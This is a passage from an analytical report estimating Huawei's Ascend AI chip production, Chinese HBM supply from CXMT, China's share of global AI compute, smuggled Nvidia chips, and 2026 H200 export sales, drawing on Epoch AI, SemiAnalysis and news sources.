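CXMT did move to HBM3E, but slowly. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* said that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing it and could use it in commercial products in 2027. In late October, Reuters' sources said CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, with a yield of 20 to 30 percent, compared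 with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

Given Epoch AI's five-month lag from memory wafer to finished Ascend, wafers started in November or December would go into chips finished in 2027. For Huawei to finish the 240,000 950DTs by the end of 2026, CXMT and XMC must have made a fair amount of HBM in the first half of the year.

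They may have done, since Downing reports that Huawei is shipping HBM from a source it hasn't named. CXMT could be making more for Huawei than outsiders realise, or Huawei could have another source. Huawei could also be making only a small number of 950DTs. Bloomberg's sources expected 100,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's 320,000.

If Huawei got no Chinese HBM in time, it would make about 1.26 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's total. So the delay would matter more for later years than for the 2026 comparison.

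### Chinese HBM alone, 2026 to 2028

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also estimates how many chips Huawei could keep making if its only HBM came from CXMT and XMC.

The calculation starts with the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. Epoch AI treats SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. In the model, Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chipmakers take more. XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and all of it goes to Huawei.

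The five-month lag has a large effect while production is growing this fast. Chips finished in 2026 use memory wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was still far below 30,000 a month. The next table estimates the wafers available for each year's chips, assuming capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month, end of year | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
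| CXMT wafers started in time for the year's chips | 110,000 | 385,000 | 725,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Wafers for Huawei, including XMC's | 90,000 | 310,000 | 545,000 |

Counting 30,000 wafers a month for all of 2026 would give 360,000 wafers instead of 110,000. Epoch AI says that adjusting for year-end rates and for the lag reduces its 2026 result by a factor of four.

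In 2026, Chinese HBM is enough for 240,000 950DTs, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which is half a percent of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Huawei's output reaches just under a million H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output with a similar model, in which Nvidia gets 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

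The 3.8 percent figure for Huawei's share in 2026 includes the 950PRs and the chips with foreign memory, but the 1 percent figure for 2028 leaves them out, so the drop is not a forecast that Huawei's share will collapse. Huawei's share from chips with Chinese HBM alone doubles between 2026 and 2028. Its actual output in 2028 should be higher than the projection, because Huawei will probably still have some smuggled HBM and can make more chips with slower memory.

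Making chips with slower memory could add more to Huawei's output than smuggling. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published memory specifications through 2029 that the company plans more of these chips after the 950PR. But Huawei has announced a 960PR for 2027, and the name suggests another prefill chip. If Huawei made 1.5 million chips with slower memory in 2028, twice the number of 950PRs it planned for 2026, and each was as fast as the standard 960, they would add 1.5 million H100-equivalents and bring Huawei's output to about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's.

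### Can CXMT make that much?

The projection depends on CXMT improving its yield as well as its capacity. The 950DTs of 2026 contain about 23 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI's figures for 2028 imply about 270 million, nearly 12 times as much. The number of wafers for Huawei grows only sixfold, so each wafer has to supply about twice as much usable memory. If yield didn't improve, Huawei would make about half a million H100-equivalents in 2028 instead of nearly a million.

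CXMT may not want to make so much HBM either. Its operating margin was around 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, which is more profitable than its HBM would be. The spending plan in its stock market prospectus, for 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion), doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway. Their estimate of 100,000 wafers a month, which Epoch AI uses for 2028, allows for that pressure, so it is partly a guess about Chinese policy.

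Some outside evidence fits these inputs. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports that Citrini Research also expects CXMT's total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC bought equipment to package about 3,000 HBM wafers a month, a tenth of CXMT's figure for the end of 2026. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026.

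Still, Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for the original stockpile, for CXMT's HBM capacity and for the world HBM supply used in its Nvidia estimates. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, nothing else in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

### From a memory gap to a chip gap

Epoch AI splits the gap between Huawei and Nvidia into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte. The table gives Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

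| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei's memory problem becomes much less severe as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's faster chips offset most of the benefit. If Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte of memory stayed at 2.7 times, Huawei would reach about 3.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 instead of 1 percent.

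Part of this change comes from Huawei's own designs. The next table shows each chip's computing power per unit of memory. The specifications for the 960 and 970 are those listed by Tom's Hardware. The Rubin Ultra is Nvidia's main chip for 2028 in the model, and its figures are Epoch AI's central guess, with FP8 speed taken as half of FP4 speed.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | H100-equivalents per 100 GB |
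|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, small version | 0.51 | 96 GB | 0.53 |
| Ascend 950DT, large version | 0.51 | 144 GB | 0.35 |
| Ascend 960 | 1.01 | 288 GB | 0.35 |
| Ascend 970 | 2.02 | 288 GB | 0.70 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.27 | 288 GB | 0.79 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | about 9.6 | 256 GB | 3.75 |

The 960 is twice as fast as the 950DT but uses three times as much HBM as the small version of the 950DT. As long as HBM supply limits production, switching from small 950DTs to 960s would reduce the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes by a third.

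The 970 would give Huawei more compute per gigabyte of memory, because it doubles the speed without adding memory, but it isn't due until late 2028. Huawei could also keep making chips with little memory. The 270 million gigabytes projected for 2028 would be enough for 2.8 million small 950DTs, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. SMIC would then have to supply 5.6 million good dies, plus more to cover packaging losses.

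The Rubin Ultra figures are uncertain. Early reports put the chip's memory at a terabyte, but Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is in short supply. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes in its central case. It also assumes the chip will be slightly faster than Rubin, though it thinks the chip could be anywhere from no faster to twice as fast.

These guesses about a chip that Nvidia hasn't finished designing affect how fast each chip is, and also how many Nvidia can make, because the model divides a fixed supply of HBM among the chips. If all of Nvidia's 2028 output changed in proportion, 192 gigabytes per chip would put Huawei at about 0.75 percent of Nvidia's computing power. A terabyte per chip and twice Rubin's speed would put it at about 2.2 percent, roughly three times as high.

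### Ten times as much smuggled HBM

Epoch AI also tested whether smuggling could close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would rise from just under a million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and SMIC probably couldn't keep up with it. The 950 and 960 use the same manufacturing process, and the next process, for the 970, should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Huawei will therefore have to get most of its planned speed increases by putting more silicon in each package.

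If a 960 needs twice as much compute silicon as a 950, it would take four 400-square-millimetre dies. Making eleven million 960s would then take about 90,000 SMIC wafers a month at the yields estimated above. SMIC reportedly wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month for all its advanced chips. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but 11 percent is best treated as an upper limit.

### Measuring bandwidth instead

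Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, than on arithmetic performance. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would ship chips with the combined bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. Those figures are 1.4 percent and 3.2 percent of Nvidia's totals, about three times the corresponding percentages for arithmetic performance.

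Epoch AI gives bandwidth shares only for chips with Chinese HBM. If the 950PRs and the chips with foreign memory are included, Huawei's 2026 output would have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or 5.6 percent of Nvidia's. For companies that mostly run decode, this share may be a better guide to Huawei's supply than the 3.8 percent for arithmetic.

The 2028 figure depends on how good CXMT's HBM becomes. Huawei says the 960 will have 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If it uses eight stacks, each must supply 1.2 terabytes per second, about the maximum for standard HBM3E. CXMT's first HBM3E falls short of SK Hynix's, but Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop a custom design faster than the industry standard.

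### Software and large clusters

Epoch AI's totals don't account for software, so they overstate Huawei's strength relative to Nvidia while its CANN software lags behind Nvidia's CUDA. That gap could shrink, because Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and so have a strong reason to tune their programs for Ascends and report problems to Huawei. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code, and its Ascend 950 has hardware that can run programs written in the style CUDA uses.

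Large clusters might help Huawei more. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that all of them can send data at full speed at once. Huawei's next machine joins 8,192 chips, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and another layer of switches connecting eight groups. It can't guarantee full speed when all the chips send data at once, because data between distant chips has to pass through links that other chips are using.

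Whether that matters depends on the job. Some AI models consist of many smaller "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts across thousands of chips gives the model more memory. Huawei says 96 percent of the messages between them are only two bytes long, so high-bandwidth links are less important. Training can involve much heavier traffic. Huawei hasn't published how fast data can move from one half of the machine to the other, which outsiders would need to know to judge how well it handles that traffic.

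The H100-equivalent count also leaves out price. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar and the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since quoted $37,000 for the 950DT, which means the B300 offers over six times as much speed and nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

### An optimistic 2030

Some analysts expect China's memory makers to process 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI raised that to two million and assumed that 30 percent would go to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Companies other than CXMT would have to supply a good part of this. According to Citrini, China's government is pushing CXMT to share its technology with smaller firms, but TrendForce says one of them, JHICC, so far makes only small amounts of the older HBM2E.

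Epoch AI then assumed that Huawei would use the memory in the Ascend 980. Huawei hasn't published that chip's specifications, so Epoch AI assumed it would have twice the 970's speed and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

The comparison with Nvidia's output two years earlier is meant to favor Huawei. If Nvidia's output only doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's share would be 6 to 9 percent. The estimate also again leaves out SMIC's production capacity. A 980 would be eight times as fast as a 950 and would need several times as much silicon unless the manufacturing process were much better.

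Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of compute circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to use it in phone chips first and in an Ascend chip only in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips made on a much denser process.

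## China's share of the AI compute that exists

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other estimates put China's share at 10 or 15 percent. The estimates differ partly because some count chips that Chinese companies own and others count chips in China. They also cover different dates, during a period when the world's total was roughly tripling each year.

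All of these figures measure the stock of compute rather than one year's production. China's stock includes Nvidia chips that it imported before US rules blocked them, so Huawei's output alone isn't enough to calculate it.

### What Chinese companies own

Epoch AI estimates how many leading chips each maker has sold since 2022, then divides those chips among the buyers. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascends to Chinese customers, along with the chips Nvidia designed for China (the H20 and the earlier A800 and H800). It also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 percent of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first US controls in 2022.

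The Nvidia chips come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 adds about 710,000, for a total of about 1.1 million. The next table breaks this down by year, in millions of H100-equivalents, using the world totals estimated earlier. It leaves out Huawei's output before 2024.

| | Nvidia chips sold to China | Huawei | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 0.18 | not counted | 1.6 | 11% |
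| 2024 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 5.1 | 6% |
| 2025 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 13.7 | 4% |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 20.4 | 5.4% |

China's share fell because it lost access to Nvidia's better chips. China accounted for about 20 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales until late 2023 and about 13 percent from February 2024 to April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its share of the computing power Nvidia sold fell much more. By 2024 Chinese companies were buying H20s, which made up only 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold that year.

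Huawei's output tripled in 2025, growing slightly faster than the world total. The increase did not make up for the missing Nvidia chips, but it made Huawei the largest source of computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speeds.

Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, more than four times as many as all Chinese companies combined. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, had about 850,000. The five largest US owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

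The 5 percent figure leaves out chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals, which Epoch AI doesn't track. Their 2025 cards add up to roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. The figure also excludes Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It counts chips when their makers sell them, so some may still have been in warehouses.

### What is located in China

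A second approach is to list the existing large AI clusters and add up their speeds. Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did this in April 2025 and found that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the total and China 15 percent.

Much of the difference between 15 percent and 5 percent comes from their different dates. At the end of 2024, a few months before the paper appeared, the world had about 6.7 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had legally acquired about 0.5 million, or 7.5 percent. A list of clusters would also include smuggled chips if researchers knew about the buildings that held them. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 159,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in 2024 brings China's share to about 10 percent.

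Older chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers could account for some of the remaining gap, but sampling probably explains some of it too. A list of known clusters gives the right share only if it covers the same fraction of each country's computing power. Suppose China had 10 percent of the world's computing power, and the list covered 30 percent of China's but only 20 percent of everyone else's. China's share of the list would then be about 14 percent.

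The error could also go the other way. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data, which ran to July 2025, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they included only verified systems. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was too little information. But coverage of other countries is also incomplete, so China's true share could still be lower than the data suggest.

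The newest estimate of where AI compute is located is also the best available, because it uses trade records and doesn't depend on someone having noticed a particular data centre. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that combines customs data with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself.

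Customs records can also reveal some smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A smuggler may hide a shipment from the exporting country, and a separate importer may then declare it truthfully to Chinese customs because owning the servers is legal in China.

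Neither location estimate shows how large individual clusters are, which matters for training the biggest models. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites RAND as saying that the US advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

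### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes its own totals. Tao reports that the country had 788 exaflops of AI computing power at FP16 in June 2025, according to figures released at the 2025 China Computing Power Conference. An exaflop is a million teraflops, so this equals about 800,000 H100s.

The official figure is close to Epoch AI's. If Huawei's production was steady through 2025, Epoch AI's method gives about 840,000 H100-equivalents for the middle of that year. IDC projected that the official total would reach 1,037 exaflops by December, or 1.05 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's 1.1 million.

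Part of this agreement must be luck, because the two totals cover different chips. An official count of data-centre capacity should include chips from before 2022 and from Huawei's Chinese rivals, and perhaps smuggled ones, but it may miss some private clusters and chips that owners have bought but not yet installed. Without a breakdown by chip or owner, outsiders cannot tell how large these omissions are. Still, the official total does not support the idea that China has several times as much computing power as outsiders think.

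IDC also projected that China would have 2,782 exaflops by 2028, or about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia sold slightly more than that in the last quarter of 2025. The projection looks too low, since Huawei's expected production in 2026 would by itself take China nearly halfway from its 2025 level to the projected 2028 level.

### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Smuggled chips are the largest omission from the ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is more than Chinese companies had legally bought from Nvidia since 2022, and would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

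The estimate combines two methods. One starts from known cases of diversion, in which chips leave the legal supply chain before they reach their stated buyer. Indictments and news investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, worth 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that computing power:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The servers held chips worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of them reached China, though it also suggests that most of them did.
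- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg. The missing 50,000 are worth about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved that they went to China.

Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and scales up the result to cover undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling. It chose that number partly by comparison with the detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The diversion method gives 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

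The detection rate is the least certain part of this calculation. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, a range that changes the answer by a factor of eight. US officials have suggested that they are missing cases. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that his enforcement staff had more leads than they could handle, and asked for money to expand the unit from 299 positions to 669.

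The other method is based on resale inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and some vendors advertise openly. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which could be from 204 to 12,000. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The result is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

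Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, covered only 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended its estimate to 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's summary of both, in H100-equivalents.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
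| 2024 | 103,000 | same as CNAS | 159,000 |
| 2025 | not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Through 2025 | not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval | 13,000 to 599,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's chip count is only about 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, but the two estimates differ more in computing power because they assume different types of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, because the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both described a large trade in them. ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

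The agreement among the three is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed its resale method. The Malaysian trade data provide a more independent check. At the Supermicro case's price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion discrepancy would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is plausible for a single route if the total is 660,000, and it makes a total far below 290,000 hard to believe.

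Adding smuggled chips and those from Huawei's Chinese rivals explains most of the difference between the ownership and customs estimates:

| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's and legally sold Nvidia chips | 1.1 million | 5% |
| With other Chinese makers' 2025 chips | 1.4 million | 7% |
| With smuggled chips, low end | 1.7 million | 8% |
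| With smuggled chips, median | 2.0 million | 10% |
| With smuggled chips, high end | 3.0 million | 14% |

The median roughly matches the 10 percent that Epoch AI estimated from customs records. The comparison is imprecise because that estimate may include part of 2026 and some smuggled chips never appear in any country's records.

### H200 shipments in 2026

Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China could have changed the country's position quickly, since a million of the chips would have nearly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies legally owned. By November 2026 Nvidia had sold those companies only about 100,000, mostly because of the Chinese government.

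IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap in the January export rule would allow exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s to China. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March. It then stopped production while it waited for Beijing's approval and reportedly used the factory capacity for its newer Rubin chips. In mid-March Huang said production would restart.

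IFP wrote that the full amount would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China could make in 2026. That ratio now looks much too high, because Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100-equivalents, and a million H200s would be only slightly more than that.

By May, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but few chips shipped. At a House hearing on 14 July, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping, but called the number very small, according to Legis1. The government had approved about $10 billion of licences by then. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible that week.

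Beijing was holding the chips back because it wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. It had already ordered data centres with state support to use only domestic chips, even if that meant replacing foreign ones in unfinished projects. Every H200 purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could have a limited number of H200s for training, but should use Chinese processors for inference.

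ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s in August, the first sizeable deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. The US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000. Beijing wanted most of the chips to stay off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power for them.

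By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

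IFP reports a price of $27,000 per H200, so $2.4 billion comes to about 90,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were under $1 billion, or fewer than 37,000 chips. The next table shows how the number shrank at each stage, with the licences converted at the same price.

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies, January | more than 2 million |
| Allowed by the US cap, IFP's estimate | 787,000 to 1 million |
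| Covered by US licences, July | about 370,000 |
| Beijing's likely approvals, reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia up to 25 October | 90,000 to 125,000 |

Nvidia can't have recorded most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as sales, because they would have brought in about $16 billion. If Beijing let them all in, they would add more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, so they matter for any estimate of China's computing power in 2027.

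Nvidia's sales came to only about 4 percent of the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario. McGuire had warned that that many chips would let China build some of the largest AI data centres in the world and compete with American companies to build them in other countries. His worry was reasonable for three million chips, which would have provided almost three times the computing power that Chinese companies legally owned when he wrote.

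Chinese companies are still short of good chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $107,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Sellers wanted over 20 million yuan for Blackwell servers, which usually cost more than H200 servers with the same number of chips.

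Some buyers have turned to weaker Nvidia products that don't need a licence. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card had the computing power of an H20, three million would equal about 450,000 H100s, though Nvidia may deliver far fewer. Epoch AI's ownership figures would exclude these cards because they cover only Nvidia's data-centre chips.

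### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, made what he called a rough forecast of how much computing power China would acquire in 2026 from all sources. He expected 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent would come from legal H200 imports and 25 percent from Ascends made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign foundries made for Huawei through front companies.

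To compare this with later estimates, the table converts B300s to H100s at two rates, 2.27 H100s per B300 (Epoch AI's FP8 measure) and about four (IFP's measure).

| Source | Grunewald, B300-equivalents | Grunewald, H100-equivalents | Later evidence, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 192,000 | 440,000 to 770,000 | 90,000 to 125,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 80,000 | 180,000 to 320,000 | up to 880,000 |
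| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 48,000 | 110,000 to 190,000 | no estimate for 2026 |
| Total | 320,000 | 730,000 to 1.3 million | about 1 million, plus smuggled chips |

Grunewald's forecast was far too high for H200s and far too low for Ascends. The 880,000 is Epoch AI's figure for all of Huawei's output, including chips with leftover TSMC dies, so a little of it might belong in his third row. Even so, Ascends made in China will probably total at least twice what he expected.

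His forecast for H200s was reasonable given the US rule. If a B300 counts as four H100s, the forecast implies about 770,000 H200s, just below IFP's range for the US cap. He seems to have expected Washington's limit to matter most, but Beijing's was much stricter. For Ascends, he expected the memory shortage to hold down production, but over 40 percent of Epoch AI's total comes from the 950PR, which avoids the shortage.

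These two errors mostly cancel. Huawei's output and the legal H200s add up to about one million H100-equivalents, which is within his interval whether a B300 counts as four H100s or 2.27. If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI thinks they did in 2025, the total would be nearly 1.5 million, which is still within the interval at four H100s per B300 but slightly above it at 2.27.

Smuggling in 2026 is hard to predict. Epoch AI notes that the break-up of several large operations may have reduced it. High prices for H200 servers suggest that supply has not kept up with demand, but they also give smugglers more reason to take risks. At the July hearing, a Republican congressman questioned Kessler about guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

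China's share of legally owned computing power almost certainly fell again in 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the world adds about 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The one million China adds would bring its legally owned stock to about 2.1 million out of 55 million worldwide, or just under 4 percent.

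### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which US rules generally allow as long as neither the customer nor its purpose is on a list of banned ones. Every estimate above counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company or to the country where the data centre is.

The amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud is unknown, because cloud companies don't publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. It starts from the roughly 16 million that the main US cloud companies own and estimates how much could be left for Chinese customers after American AI developers rent theirs.

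The true figure is probably much closer to the bottom of that range. Cloud companies use a large part of their chips for their own products, such as Google's search engine and AI models, and they have many customers besides AI developers and Chinese companies. Nine million H100-equivalents would be eight times what Chinese companies legally owned, and renting that many would cost about $160 billion a year at $2 an hour per H100, far more than Chinese AI companies could pay.

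One large deal suggests that the low end is realistic. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, says ByteDance and Oracle's biggest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That would be between 570,000 and one million H100-equivalents. One Chinese company may therefore be renting about as much computing power at one site as smugglers brought into China in two years. Grunewald also says ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, but Epoch AI describes OpenAI as Oracle's largest cloud customer, with ByteDance as another.

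Counting even the minimum of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents along with the two million located in China, Chinese companies would have had the use of about 13 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Rented computing power is less secure than owned chips, however, because Washington could order American cloud companies to stop serving Chinese customers but can't switch off the chips already in China.

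## Why the estimates differ, and how fast China's share could grow

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips to nearly 1.2 million, and those for 2026 from 250,000 to more than five million. The table lists the main ones by date. A blank cell means the source gave no figure for that year.

| Source | Date | What it counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
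| Wall Street Journal | Apr 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs delivered | | over 800,000 | | |
| Commerce Department | Jun 2025 | Ascend "production capacity" | | 200,000 or fewer | | |
| Epoch AI, early figure | 2025 | Huawei's reported target | | 400,000 | | |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Huawei AI chips sold | 200,000 to 450,000 | 1 million | | |
| Patel and colleagues | Sep 2025 | Ascends shipped (2026: Chinese HBM only) | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | |
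| Patel and colleagues | Sep 2025 | Ascends possible with unlimited memory | | 1.175 million | over 5 million | |
| Bloomberg | Sep 2025 | Compute dies | | up to 1 million | up to 1.6 million | |
| US officials | Dec 2025 | 910Cs Huawei could make | | | "a few million" | |
| McGuire, median | Dec 2025 | Scenario | | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high | Dec 2025 | Scenario | | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
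| IDC | Apr 2026 | Cards shipped | | 812,000 | | |
| Wall Street Journal | by Sep 2026 | Ascends Huawei expects to ship | | | 1.5 million | |
| Epoch AI | Sep 2026 | Ascends made | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The 2027 column is nearly empty. McGuire's figures are scenarios, and after 2026 Epoch AI's model covers only chips with Chinese HBM.

### Reconciling the 2025 figures

Converting every estimate to finished packages removes some of the spread. Bloomberg's figure of one million, for example, is a count of dies and comes to fewer packages than SemiAnalysis's 805,000. The next table leaves out SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.175 million, which assumes unlimited memory.

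| Estimate for 2025 | Packages | Compute dies in them |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | up to 200,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 million |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 0.8 million |
| Bloomberg | about 700,000 | 1.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC | 812,000 | not given |
| Nvidia | 1 million | 1 to 2 million |

The distinction between dies made in China and dies made by TSMC might also explain the Commerce Department's number. By Patel and colleagues' count of shipments, Huawei needed about 2.46 million dies, so it needed some from SMIC only if TSMC supplied fewer than that. If TSMC supplied two million, SMIC made the other 460,000, enough for about 180,000 910Cs after packaging losses. The remaining 620,000 or so chips of 2025 would then contain TSMC dies.

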